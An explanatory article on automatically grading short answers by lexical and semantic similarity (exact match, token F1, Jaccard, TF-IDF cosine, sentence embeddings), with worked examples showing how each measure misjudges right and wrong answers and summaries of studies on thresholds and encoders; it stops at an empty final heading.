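# Lexical and semantic similarity for grading short generated answers: Jaccard, TF-IDF and sentence-embedding scores

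## What does it mean to grade a short answer by similarity?

Grading by similarity is a way of marking short written answers automatically. A program compares a candidate answer, written by a student or a language model, with a reference answer that someone has already judged correct. The more alike the two are, the more credit the candidate answer gets. Researchers use the method to test language models, and online courses use it to mark quizzes. The answers are often a single word or number and seldom longer than a sentence.

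Suppose the question is "How many apples are there?", the reference answer is "There are four apples", and the candidates are "4", "four", "There are 4 apples" and "There are five apples". A person would mark only "There are five apples" wrong. A program that accepts only exact matches would reject all four. Counting shared words is arguably worse, because "There are five apples" shares three words with the reference, while "four" shares one and "4" shares none. The wrong answer therefore scores higher than two right ones and ties with "There are 4 apples".

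Only one of the four words in the reference gives the answer. The other three repeat the question, so any candidate that also repeats the question gets credit for those three words even if its answer is wrong.

### From two texts to a verdict

A similarity grader first splits each text into tokens, the units it will compare, which are usually words and numbers but sometimes pieces of words. "There are four apples" yields four tokens and "4" yields one. The grader then normalises the tokens, rewriting them in a common form to remove trivial differences. Many programs normalise the whole string before splitting it, with much the same result. The grader then computes a score, typically between 0 and 1, and marks the candidate correct if the score reaches a threshold.

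Language models tend to surround an answer with other text, so grading often requires extracting the answer first. The checking program in *Omni-R1* (2026) looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:", takes the text after it, and strips openings like "Answer is" before comparing.

How the text is normalised before comparison decides many grades. One common set of rules comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*, 2016), a collection of reading questions about Wikipedia passages. Its metrics ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) also converts everything to lower case and removes surplus spaces. Even these mild rules can delete a whole answer, such as "A" in reply to a question about vitamins. Before normalising anything, the *SAGE-QA* program records whether the model declined to answer, so an answer that normalisation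 empties is not counted as a refusal.

None of these rules turns "4" into "four". Numbers need their own rules, which differ between datasets, even within a single study. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reads answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as numbers, so 64, 64.0 and 64.00 are the same answer. For the harder problems of the MATH dataset, it tidies the notation and then compares strings, with an exception for plain decimals, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as different answers.

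The simplest score is exact match: 1 if candidate and reference are the same string after normalisation, otherwise 0. Where a question has several references, matching any one of them is enough. Token F1 is softer and gives partial credit. It doubles the number of tokens the two texts share and divides by the number of tokens in both texts together. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, observed that research on question answering relied almost exclusively on these two. On the apples question they give:

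| Candidate | Correct? | Exact match | Tokens shared | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "four" | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "There are 4 apples" | yes | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| "There are five apples" | no | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |

No threshold on these scores separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. The threshold must be 0.40 or lower to accept "four", but then it also accepts "There are five apples". To accept "4", it must be zero, which accepts every answer.

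One fix is to write more references. With "4", "four" and "There are 4 apples" on the list, exact match grades all four candidates correctly. Moodle's *Short-Answer question type*, a help page for teachers who use that course software, advises running a new question once for no points and then adding the acceptable answers that students gave. This works well when a question has few correct answers. Bulian and colleagues point out that adding references is expensive and has diminishing returns, since a question may have many correct answers.

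### Similarity is a stand-in for equivalence

Exact match and token F1 measure lexical similarity, the overlap of words or characters. Jaccard similarity and TF-IDF cosine similarity are also lexical. Jaccard divides the number of distinct tokens two texts share by the number of distinct tokens in both texts combined, and TF-IDF gives more weight to words that few texts contain. Some lexical measures work letter by letter. For example, Canvas' *How do I create a Fill in the Blank question* explains that the course platform's "Close Enough" setting limits the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one word into another. This allows for typing errors, but it can rate a wrong number as closer than the right one. If the correct answer is "four", then "five" is three edits away and "4" is four edits away.

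Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning. Programs estimate it from sentence embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) includes a grader that embeds the student's answer and the reference answer separately and grades by their cosine. No words have to match, so "4" might score well against "There are four apples". But texts can be close in meaning and still give different answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, object that general-purpose encoders, the networks that produce such vectors, capture overall topic. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" therefore score as highly similar, although they contradict each other.

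A grader has to establish answer equivalence, which means deciding whether two answers to the same question deserve the same verdict. That depends on the question, but a similarity score is usually computed without it. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) takes an example from the rules of quiz competitions. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is located and the reference is "France", the answer "Europe" is not specific enough and counts as wrong. If the question is whether a certain treaty was signed in America or in Europe and the reference is again "France", "Europe" is correct. A score computed from the two strings alone is the same in both cases, so any fixed threshold must give one wrong verdict.

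Two answers can overlap equally with their references but deserve different grades. Li and colleagues give the examples of "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021", which both have a token F1 of 0.5. They accept the name because it is a familiar variant, but reject the year because a question about when someone took office requires the full date. An answer can also be correct when it leaves out words that the question supplies. Bulian and colleagues cite the answer "secondary school" where the reference is "secondary school teachers". The two are equivalent only because the question asked which types of teachers were retiring.

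Their definition of equivalence depends on which answer is the reference. A candidate may replace the reference if, given the question and the passage, it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. In the Eiffel Tower example, "France" should pass when the reference is "Europe" because it adds a relevant detail, but "Europe" should not pass when the reference is "France". Jaccard, token F1 and cosine similarity give the same score whichever text comes first, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

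Researchers disagree on whether equivalence should be one-way. For one of their scores, Sekharan and colleagues require mutual equivalence, so a candidate loses credit for a meaningful addition as well as for an omission. The one-way definition seems better for most short factual questions, where a true extra detail does no harm, but it needs a rule against hedging. The grading instructions in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allow extra details but not several possible answers with no choice between them. Word overlap gives high scores to this kind of hedge. "There are four or five apples" contains every word of the reference and has a token F1 of 0.80, higher than all four of the original candidates.

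### Where programs grade this way, and why cheap measures persist

Much of this grading takes place in benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare language models. Designers can make a benchmark easier to grade by limiting the form of its answers. Each question in *GAIA* (2023), a test for AI assistants, has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. A prompt specifies the format, and a "quasi exact match" then applies normalisation suited to the type of answer. Grading needs more rules in a language such as Polish, whose words change form a great deal. For a benchmark in Polish, *PUMA* (2026) normalises the text and checks it against lists of words and phrases that a response must contain or avoid.

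The same checks are also used in training, where the grade becomes the reward a model learns from. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses its checkers for both purposes. Depending on the dataset, the checker is exact match, a program that compares mathematical values, or, for trivia, a language model.

Student marking uses similar methods. By default, a Moodle short answer must exactly match one of the teacher's accepted answers. Teachers can loosen this with an asterisk, which matches any run of characters. The help page warns that the pattern "fuel*oxygen" also accepts "fuel but not oxygen". For the apples question, "\*four\*" would accept "fourteen".

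A language model prompted to grade candidate answers avoids many of these problems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* instructs its grader to accept equivalent names, spellings, dates and number formats, which covers "4" and "four". *CorpusQA* (2026) uses such a grader on the grounds that simple string matching cannot handle complex numbers and varied phrasing.

Simple measures remain in use partly because they cost less. Li and colleagues attribute the popularity of exact match to its being efficient and easy to interpret, and describe language-model graders as slower and more expensive. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, put the cost of one full evaluation pass, with 129,626 samples from 32 benchmarks, at between 49 and 324 US dollars depending on the commercial model. A laboratory can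 afford that once, but the cost adds up for a team that re-runs the evaluation on every version of a model, or for a training run that needs grades for millions of answers.

Reproducibility is the stronger reason to grade by similarity. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, keep Jaccard and TF-IDF as baselines for grading school science answers because they are transparent and reproducible, whereas a language model's output may vary between runs. Anyone can recompute a word overlap by hand and see why a candidate failed. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* reduces the variation in its judge by switching off randomness and using fixed hardware, which makes the output almost deterministic. String measures don't guarantee comparable results either. Lee and colleagues stress that the scores depend on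 the prompt and the metric's settings, so two teams reporting "exact match" may have measured different things.

Choosing a grading method also means trading one kind of error for another. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes rule-based checks as strict and prone to missing correct answers that are worded differently, and model judges as flexible but less reliable. Many systems therefore use both. Sekharan and colleagues give full credit to every exact match and send only the remaining answers to a language model.

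### Checking a grader against people

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers. A false accept is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false reject is a correct answer that it marks wrong. With token F1 and a threshold of 0.5, the apples question produces one false accept, "There are five apples", and two false rejects, "4" and "four". Which error matters more depends on the use. A false reject lowers a student's score, while a false accept in training rewards a model for a wrong answer. *Omni-R1* emphasizes avoiding false accepts in its checker.

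A useless automatic grader can still agree with people on a large share of verdicts. If people mark 80 of 100 answers wrong, a program that rejects everything agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by its maximum possible value, 1 minus the chance agreement. For the program that rejects everything, chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative when agreement is below chance.

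Kappa and the two error counts depend on the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the apples question, token F1 scores the correct answers "4" and "four" below the wrong answer "There are five apples", and scores the correct answer "There are 4 apples" the same as the wrong one. That gives half a point out of three, an AUC of about 0.17. Even when AUC is high, a large share of the accepted answers can be wrong if correct answers are rare.

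Pearson correlation, written *r*, suits grades that come in degrees. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a teacher gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 points and a program scores them 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, *r* is exactly 1, even though the program's scores barely differ and don't show what the passing score should be.

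## How do Jaccard and TF-IDF scores behave when an answer has only a few words?

Most measures of word overlap come from biology, where researchers used them to compare the species living in two places. In the formulas below, *a* is the number of distinct tokens in the reference answer, *b* is the number in the candidate answer, and *s* is the number they share.

| Measure | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
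| Jaccard | s / (a + b − s) | Paul Jaccard compared the plants of different areas around 1901; Grove Karl Gilbert had used the same ratio in 1884 to check predictions |
| Dice | 2s / (a + b) | Lee Dice (1945) and Thorvald Sørensen (1948) arrived at it independently in ecology |
| Overlap coefficient | s / (the smaller of a and b) | George Gaylord Simpson compared the mammals of different continents in the 1940s |
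| TF-IDF cosine | cosine of the angle between two vectors of word weights | Karen Spärck Jones introduced the weighting in 1972 for searching documents |

Token F1 is nearly the same as Dice. *BOS Summary* (2026), which uses it to score answers to questions about a passage, computes it from precision (P), the share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference, and recall (R), the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the candidate. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), which simplifies to the ratio given earlier. It differs from Dice only in that *SQuAD* treats each answer as a "bag" of tokens, so a repeated word counts each time it occurs, though answers of a few words seldom repeat any.

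Jaccard and Dice always rank candidates in the same order, because Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. A Dice threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as a Jaccard threshold of 1/3, so reporting both scores adds no information.

TF-IDF cosine takes more steps. The program first needs a corpus, a collection of texts that shows how common each word is. From the corpus it gives each word an inverse document frequency, or idf, which is lower for words found in many texts. The default formula in scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a guide to a widely used Python library, is

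idf = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df)) + 1

where *n* is the number of texts in the corpus and *df* is the number that contain the word. The program multiplies each idf by the number of times the word occurs in the answer, which turns the answer into a vector of weights. To compare two answers, it multiplies their weights word by word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. (The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.) Only shared words add to the top of this fraction, but every word adds to the bottom.

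### Few words, few possible scores

If neither text has more than four distinct words, Jaccard can take only 12 values. If both have exactly four, it can take only five: 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.60 and 1. A grader that compares such four-word answers therefore gives the same results at a threshold of 0.61 as at 0.99, since both require all four words to match.

When an answer has only a few words, changing one of them changes its Jaccard or TF-IDF score a lot. Replacing one of *n* distinct words with a new one lowers Jaccard from 1 to (n − 1) / (n + 1), which is 0.98 for a hundred words, 0.82 for ten, 0.60 for four and 0.33 for two.

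When two answers have one word each, Jaccard and TF-IDF cosine are both equivalent to exact match, scoring 1 if the words are the same and 0 if they differ. The TF-IDF weights don't change this. If "Paris" has weight *w*, comparing "Paris" with "Paris" gives w² / (w × w), which is 1 whether *w* is large or small. Comparing "Paris" with "Lyon" gives 0 because the answers share no words.

### The apples example, scored in full

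The scores below use the reference "There are four apples" and take the idf weights from the two texts being compared. The tokeniser has to keep single digits, since scikit-learn's default drops one-character tokens such as "4".

With two texts, *n* is 2, so a word in both texts has a weight of ln(3/3) + 1 = 1, and a word in only one has a weight of ln(3/2) + 1 ≈ 1.405. "There are 4 apples" shares three words with the reference, so the dot product is 3. Each vector has three weights of 1 and one of 1.405, so its squared length is 3 + 1.975 = 4.975. Because the vectors have equal length, the cosine is 3 / 4.975, or about 0.603.

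| Candidate | Correct? | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap coefficient | TF-IDF cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "four" | yes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.380 |
| "There are 4 apples" | yes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.603 |
| "There are five apples" | no | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.603 |
| "There are four or five apples" | no | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.709 |

"There are 4 apples" and "There are five apples" get the same score on every measure, because each replaces "four" with one word that is not in the reference. The measures count that word as a mismatch, whatever it means. The hedged answer, which already had the highest token F1, also has the highest Jaccard and cosine scores.

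The overlap coefficient gives "four" full marks because it divides by the size of the shorter text. But it also gives full marks to the hedge, and would do the same for "apples" or "are".

Shortening both answers lowers the correct one's scores. "4 apples" and "four apples" score 1/3 on Jaccard and about 0.336 on TF-IDF cosine, while "There are 4 apples" and "There are four apples" score 0.60 and 0.603. Both pairs differ only in how the number is written, but the longer pair also shares "There are", which raises its scores even though those words only repeat the question.

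### Where the weights come from

TF-IDF could in principle fix this by giving "four" more weight than "there" or "are", but two texts are too few to calculate such weights. Each word is in either one text or both, so the weights reflect only overlap, which the cosine already uses. Their only effect is to make matching words count for less than mismatched ones. When the candidate correctly includes "four", that word therefore gets the lowest weight. Without idf weights, the cosine would be 0.75 instead of 0.603 for "There are 4 apples", and 0.50 instead of 0.380 for "four".

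When the corpus is only the two answers being compared, the choice of idf formula can affect the score more than the answers do. A common formula, ln(n / df), gives every shared word a weight of ln(2/2) = 0, so any two different answers have a cosine of 0 however many words they share. Another, which scikit-learn describes as the standard textbook version, is ln(n / (1 + df)). It gives words found in only one text a weight of 0 and all shared words the same negative weight, so "There are four apples" and "There are five apples" have identical vectors and a cosine of 1. scikit-learn's default formula gives the same pair 0.603. All three scores could correctly be reported as "TF-IDF cosine similarity".

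A larger corpus shows how common each word is, but not which answers are right. Suppose a teacher computes idf from 100 students' answers. "There", "are" and "apples" each occur in 90 of them, "four" in 60, "4" in 20 and "five" in 5. With scikit-learn's default formula, "There are 4 apples" scores 0.47 against the reference and "There are five apples" scores 0.35. The correct answer scores higher only because "five" is rarer than "4", and a rarer mismatched word makes the answer's vector longer and lowers the score. If "five" occurred in 20 answers and "4" in 5, the two scores would swap.

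IDF weights computed from general English would rightly discount "there" and "are". But "four" is a more common word than "apples", so the noun copied from the question would count for more than the number that answers it.

Scikit-learn also ignores any word missing from the corpus it used to compute the weights. If that corpus is only the reference answer, "4" and "five" are both ignored, and the scores for "There are 4 apples" and "There are five apples" both rise to 0.87. A wrong answer can therefore lose less for using a word outside the corpus than for using one in it.

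The guide warns that very short texts are likely to have noisy TF-IDF values, and that recording only whether each word is present is more stable. This is a good reason to start with Jaccard for answers of a few words, and to add TF-IDF weights only if they bring the grades closer to those people gave on a marked sample.

### Word pairs and letter pairs

All the measures so far ignore word order. In scikit-learn's example, "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" have identical vectors. One remedy is to compare n-grams, runs of *n* neighbouring words, instead of single words. Runs of two and three words are called bigrams and trigrams.

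In short answers, a single mismatched word lowers the Jaccard score more when the score compares bigrams or trigrams instead of single words. "There are four apples" contains three bigrams: "there are", "are four" and "four apples". "There are 4 apples" shares only the first, so its Jaccard score falls from 3/5 with single words to 1/5 with bigrams. With trigrams it falls to 0. The wrong answer "There are five apples" gets the same scores, so longer n-grams don't help distinguish it from the correct "There are 4 apples". A one-word answer has no bigrams to compare.

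Cahyani, Fathoni and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic essay scoring*, tested n-grams on longer answers. Thirty eighth-grade pupils in Sidoarjo, Indonesia, each answered five questions on citizenship, which made 150 answers. The researchers removed punctuation, slang and common function words, then compared each answer with the teacher's model answer using TF-IDF cosine and Jaccard. They measured the error by squaring the gaps between the program's scores and the teacher's, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Lower is better. Averaged over the five questions, their figures come to:

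| Unit compared | Error with TF-IDF cosine | Error with Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 3.18 | 3.17 |
| Bigrams | 3.92 | 4.88 |
| Trigrams | 5.30 | 6.02 |

Single words worked best on average, though on the first question trigrams beat them under both measures. Cahyani and colleagues also conclude that cosine outperformed Jaccard, which they attribute to its use of word frequency. The evidence for this is weaker, because with single words the two averages are practically equal. Cosine had the smaller error on four questions but a much larger one on question 4, 5.09 against 2.73. It leads clearly only with bigrams and trigrams, where both measures do worse. The paper's text also gives Jaccard's lowest error as 1.72, but the lowest in its results table is 2.30. If word frequency explains cosine's lead, the lead should shrink on answers of a few words, where nearly every word occurs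 once.

Character n-grams are runs of letters, and comparing them can give one-word answers a score between 0 and 1. Scikit-learn's example is the misspelling "wprds" for "words". The two don't match as whole words, but they share 4 of their 8 distinct letter pairs, counting the spaces at either end. This makes the measure tolerant of typing errors and of different endings on the same word.

Jaccard similarity over character pairs is a poor guide to whether two numbers match. Counting the spaces before and after each word, "four" and "4" share no pairs, while "four" and "five" share one of nine, for a score of 0.11. "Fourteen" scores 0.40 against "four", higher than the typing error "fuor" at 0.25. Numbers written in digits have the same problem, with the year 1878 scoring 0.43 against 1887.

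### A correct answer inside a long sentence

Extra words lower most of these scores, even when the added information is true. If the reference is "There are four apples", the candidate "There are four apples in the bowl on the kitchen table" contains all of it but has ten distinct words, so its Jaccard score is 4/10. Its token F1 is 0.53, and its TF-IDF cosine, with weights from the two texts, is 0.43. The wrong answer "There are five apples" scores higher on all three.

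Jaccard penalises length more than cosine does. If the reference is a single word and the candidate is a sentence of *n* distinct words that includes it, Jaccard is 1/n and unweighted cosine is 1/√n. For ten distinct words, the scores are 0.10 and 0.32.

The same bias appears when people search for matching lists in databases. Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues (2016), in *LSH Ensemble*, compare the set {Ontario, Toronto} with two lists. A list of three provinces that includes Ontario but not Toronto has a Jaccard score of 0.25, while a list of twelve places that includes both names scores only 2/12, or 0.17. (The paper prints 0.083, which doesn't change the order.) They add that cosine and Dice share the bias, though cosine has less of it; in this example, unweighted cosine is 0.41 for both lists.

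In tests of language models, this penalty can be larger than the differences that researchers want to measure. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), when the reference is "Sweden", the answer "Sweden" gets a token F1 of 1 and "The country is Sweden" gets only 0.40. The study then used the same model throughout and changed only the prompt for answering questions about long conversations. Average F1 ranged from 18.7% to 52.9%, and the highest score came from a prompt that asked for terse answers. If two systems use different prompts, the difference in their F1 scores may largely reflect how briefly they answer.

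*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) raises the same concern, because the official programs for different memory systems use different prompts, and it simplifies answers before scoring them. In one of its examples, a correct answer ranked below a wrong one whose wording was closer to the reference, until simplification removed the extra detail. *HIVMedQA* (2025) describes a similar problem with a medical answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis with an explanation, but scored 0.20 on a version of F1 adapted to medicine.

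People's answers vary in length too, though less. *SQuAD* reports an average F1 of 86.8% when one person's answers are scored against other people's. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential phrases, such as answering "movement of the monsoon trough" instead of "monsoon trough".

Using recall alone avoids the penalty. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the candidate contains, so the long sentence about the kitchen table scores 1. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared automatic scores with human judgements of language models' answers. Recall tracked the human judgements better than any other lexical measure, and better than BERTScore, which compares learned word vectors. Only the two language-model graders did better. According to the study, this is probably because recall doesn't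 penalise wordy answers.

The overlap coefficient has a similar effect when the reference is the shorter text. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports it alongside Jaccard for sets of genes, to check that differences in size don't explain the low overlap. For grading, recall is probably the better choice, because a fragment of the reference doesn't get full marks. The answer "Apples" has an overlap coefficient of 1 with the apples reference but a recall of 0.25.

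In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula that covers the cases in between. It divides the number of shared words, *s*, by *s* plus α times the number of words found only in the reference plus β times the number found only in the candidate. Setting both α and β to 1 gives Jaccard, setting both to ½ gives Dice, and setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives recall. A grader who accepts true extra details but not omissions would choose a small β, but this can reward hedging. With β at 0, "There are four or five apples" gets full marks.

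### Thresholds do not carry over

Scores on short texts can also be low overall, so a threshold that works for one measure or one kind of text may be useless for another. *Using Semantic Similarity and Text Embedding to Measure the Social Media Echo* (Cann, Dennes and colleagues, 2022) shows how far apart the scales can be. The researchers looked for tweets about climate change that echoed press releases from environmental organisations. They drew four press releases from each of ten organisations and 24 tweets for each release, which made 960 pairs. Two people labelled a pair similar only if the tweet shared more than the general topic with the release, and about a quarter of the pairs met this standard.

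Cann and colleagues attributed the weakness of Jaccard and TF-IDF to the small number of words in a tweet. Among their 960 pairs, the highest TF-IDF cosine was 0.495 and the highest Jaccard score was 0.264. Suitable thresholds were about 0.2 for TF-IDF, 0.08 for Jaccard and 0.7 for the cosine of sentence embeddings. With these thresholds, any two of the measures agreed on more than 70% of pairs. All three could be more accurate than labelling every pair dissimilar, but Jaccard did worst once the researchers accounted for how few pairs were similar.

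The brevity of tweets may not fully explain these results. The researchers averaged similarity over the sentences of each press release, so a tweet that copied one sentence exactly could still score low. They also included only pairs with embedding scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so the lexical measures were not tested on the most obvious matches.

Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, had Google's Gemini write keywords and abstracts for 246 journal articles, then compared them with the originals. Both scores were lower for the keyword lists, which usually had five to seven entries, than for the abstracts. The average Jaccard score was 0.052 for keywords and 0.211 for abstracts, and the average TF-IDF cosine was 0.372 for keywords and 0.603 for abstracts. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in similarity, since it is harder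 to guess an author's exact keywords than to write a similar summary. But the two measures also gave different rankings of which keywords were closest to the originals. Jaccard was 0.089 for regular articles in one journal and only 0.019 for articles in another, while cosine was slightly higher for the second journal, at 0.381 compared with 0.357.

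## How does a sentence embedding score a short answer?

Jaccard and TF-IDF treat "four" and "five" as no more alike than "four" and "teapot". The cosine between two sentence embeddings can reflect degrees of likeness, which the encoder has learned from large amounts of text.

### From word pieces to one vector

Many of these encoders descend from BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT first cuts a text into word pieces, usually keeping a common word whole and splitting a rare one into several frequent strings of letters. Each piece starts with a fixed vector. Then 12 or more layers each update every piece's vector using information from the others. The resulting vectors are contextual, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

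The encoder then combines these vectors into one, a step called pooling. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three methods: using only the vector of a marker at the start of the text, taking the largest value in each position, and averaging the vectors. They made averaging the default. The pooled vector is the same size however long the text is (384 numbers in the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 768 in many others), so a program can compare a single word with a whole paragraph.

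A simplified version of the apples example shows the effect of averaging word vectors. Suppose that context has no effect, every word's vector has length 1, and different words have a cosine of 0. The answer "four" then scores 0.50 against "There are four apples", and "There are five apples" scores 0.75, the same as with plain word counts. Now suppose the encoder has learned to give the related words "four" and "five" a cosine of 0.6. "Four" still scores 0.50, but "There are five apples" rises to 0.90. Real encoders do use context, so their scores will differ, but a learned similarity between right and wrong answers will tend to raise the wrong answer's score.

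### Training decides what counts as close

Averaging BERT's vectors without further training works badly. The usual test is semantic textual similarity (STS), which uses sentence pairs that people have rated for closeness in meaning. Performance is measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. Over seven datasets, Reimers and Gurevych found a mean correlation of 0.55 for averaged BERT vectors and 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors, an older set with one fixed vector per word.

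Their own encoder reached 0.75 after training on about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled as an entailment (the first sentence implies the second), a contradiction or neither. Two copies of the network with identical weights each encoded one sentence, and a small classifier predicted the label from the two vectors and the difference between them. Correcting the classifier's mistakes also adjusted the encoder. Grading uses only the cosine between the vectors, without the classifier.

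Many later encoders use contrastive training. Each text has a partner, and the encoder learns to pick out that partner from a batch of others. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give the loss for text *i* as

loss = −ln( e^(cos(i, partner of i) / τ) / Σ e^(cos(i, partner of j) / τ) )

where the sum runs over every text *j* in the batch, including *i*, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The loss falls as a text moves closer to its own partner and away from the others.

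The other texts in a training batch are usually picked at random and cover other topics. An encoder can therefore match "The capital is Paris" to its partner among sentences about cooking and football by topic alone. It rarely has to distinguish Paris from Madrid, so training does little to move "The capital is Madrid" further from "The capital is Paris".

One remedy is to add hard negatives, which are wrong partners on the same subject. When Gao and colleagues used entailments as partners and contradictions as hard negatives, the rank correlation on an STS test rose from 0.849 to 0.862. An encoder they trained with contradictions as the correct partners still reached 0.776, compared with 0.825 for one trained without labelled pairs. An encoder can therefore do fairly well on this kind of test even when it has been trained to match contradictory sentences.

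The choice of partners also matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, trained the E5 encoders on about 270 million pairs, including Reddit posts with comments, questions with popular answers, and titles with passages. A comment is usually relevant to its post but seldom has the same meaning, although a later stage of training did use contradictions as hard negatives. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych paired sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article. The encoder learned to put a sentence saying that Alice Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988 near one saying that she gained media attention in May 2012. This helps sort text by topic, but a grader has to tell those two facts apart.

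According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), which texts an encoder scores as similar depends entirely on its training, and an encoder trained on paraphrases may not put a question near its correct answer, since the two use different words.

Negation is a hard test for sentence embeddings because it reverses a sentence's meaning but keeps its topic. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), similarity in such embeddings mainly reflects topic and fails to capture negation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) gives an example using the encoder GTE-large, in which the reference answer and its negation had the second-highest cosine similarity of the sentence pairs compared. Only the reference answer and the conclusion of the model's response scored higher.

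### When the answer is a single word

A one-word answer gives the encoder no context. "Mercury" could mean a planet, a metal or a god, and the encoder usually receives only the answer, without the question that would make the meaning clear. A single word is also unlike the sentences that make up most training data.

Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven embedding models on pairs of single words. One set of pairs, SimLex-999, has human ratings of strict similarity, so "car" and "automobile" rate high while "car" and "road" rate low. Rank correlations between the models' scores and these ratings ranged from −0.07 for Voyage AI's voyage-3, which is no better than chance, to 0.60 for Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.29, while all-mpnet-base-v2, with 110 million, reached 0.54.

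All seven models scored higher on MEN-3000, where people rated how *related* two words are, than on SimLex-999. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.78 on MEN-3000 and 0.57 on SimLex-999. The two sets contain different words, so the gap isn't purely due to relatedness, but it fits what contrastive training rewards. This is a problem for grading because a wrong answer can be closely related to the right one, as "Madrid" is to "Paris".

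Adding a short prompt, such as "meaning: dog" instead of "dog", often helped a lot. With the best prompt for each, voyage-3 rose to 0.59 on SimLex-999 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B to 0.57. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Ranjan used the same ratings to choose the best of eight formats and to measure the gain. Some formats lowered scores instead. On a third set of word pairs, one prompt lowered all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.74 to 0.65, and a single space before each word lowered text-embedding-3-large from 0.72 to 0.55. Two graders using the same model could therefore get different scores if only one trims spaces.

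*SEFORA* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when comparing pieces of teachers' feedback on student writing. The cosines from text-embedding-3-large depended heavily on the context supplied with each text. The highest Pearson correlation with human scores, 0.67, came from adding a phrase that described the text as an instructor's feedback. A grader could also add context by putting the question before both answers. This would help the encoder represent the right sense of "Mercury", but every candidate would then share more words with the reference, which would probably raise the scores of wrong answers too.

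Sentence embeddings work better on short sentences than on single words. *ALEE* (2026) changed the meaning of one sentence in texts of various lengths and tested whether encoders could detect the change. The encoders performed about 15% worse on paragraphs than on single sentences, because the altered sentence is a smaller part of a longer text.

Embeddings can also carry useful information about answers shorter than a sentence. *From Small to Large* (2026) used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare language models' answers with answer keys that averaged 3.4 words. The mean cosine similarity was 0.284 for answers that a language-model judge marked incorrect and 0.695 for the comparison group. These averages don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap, and an off-topic answer is much easier to catch than a plausible wrong answer.

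Length is a further difficulty because it can change the cosine even between texts with unrelated content. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the encoder BGE-base, the average cosine between different comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With all-mpnet-base-v2 it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, so the effect depends on the encoder.

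Liu and Shu compared texts cut to the same length, at least 10 words, so their experiment doesn't directly cover comparing a one-word reference with a full-sentence candidate. But it suggests that part of the cosine for such a pair may reflect length and style instead of the answer, unless the grader first rewrites one text to match the other.

### Comparing token by token, or encoding both answers together

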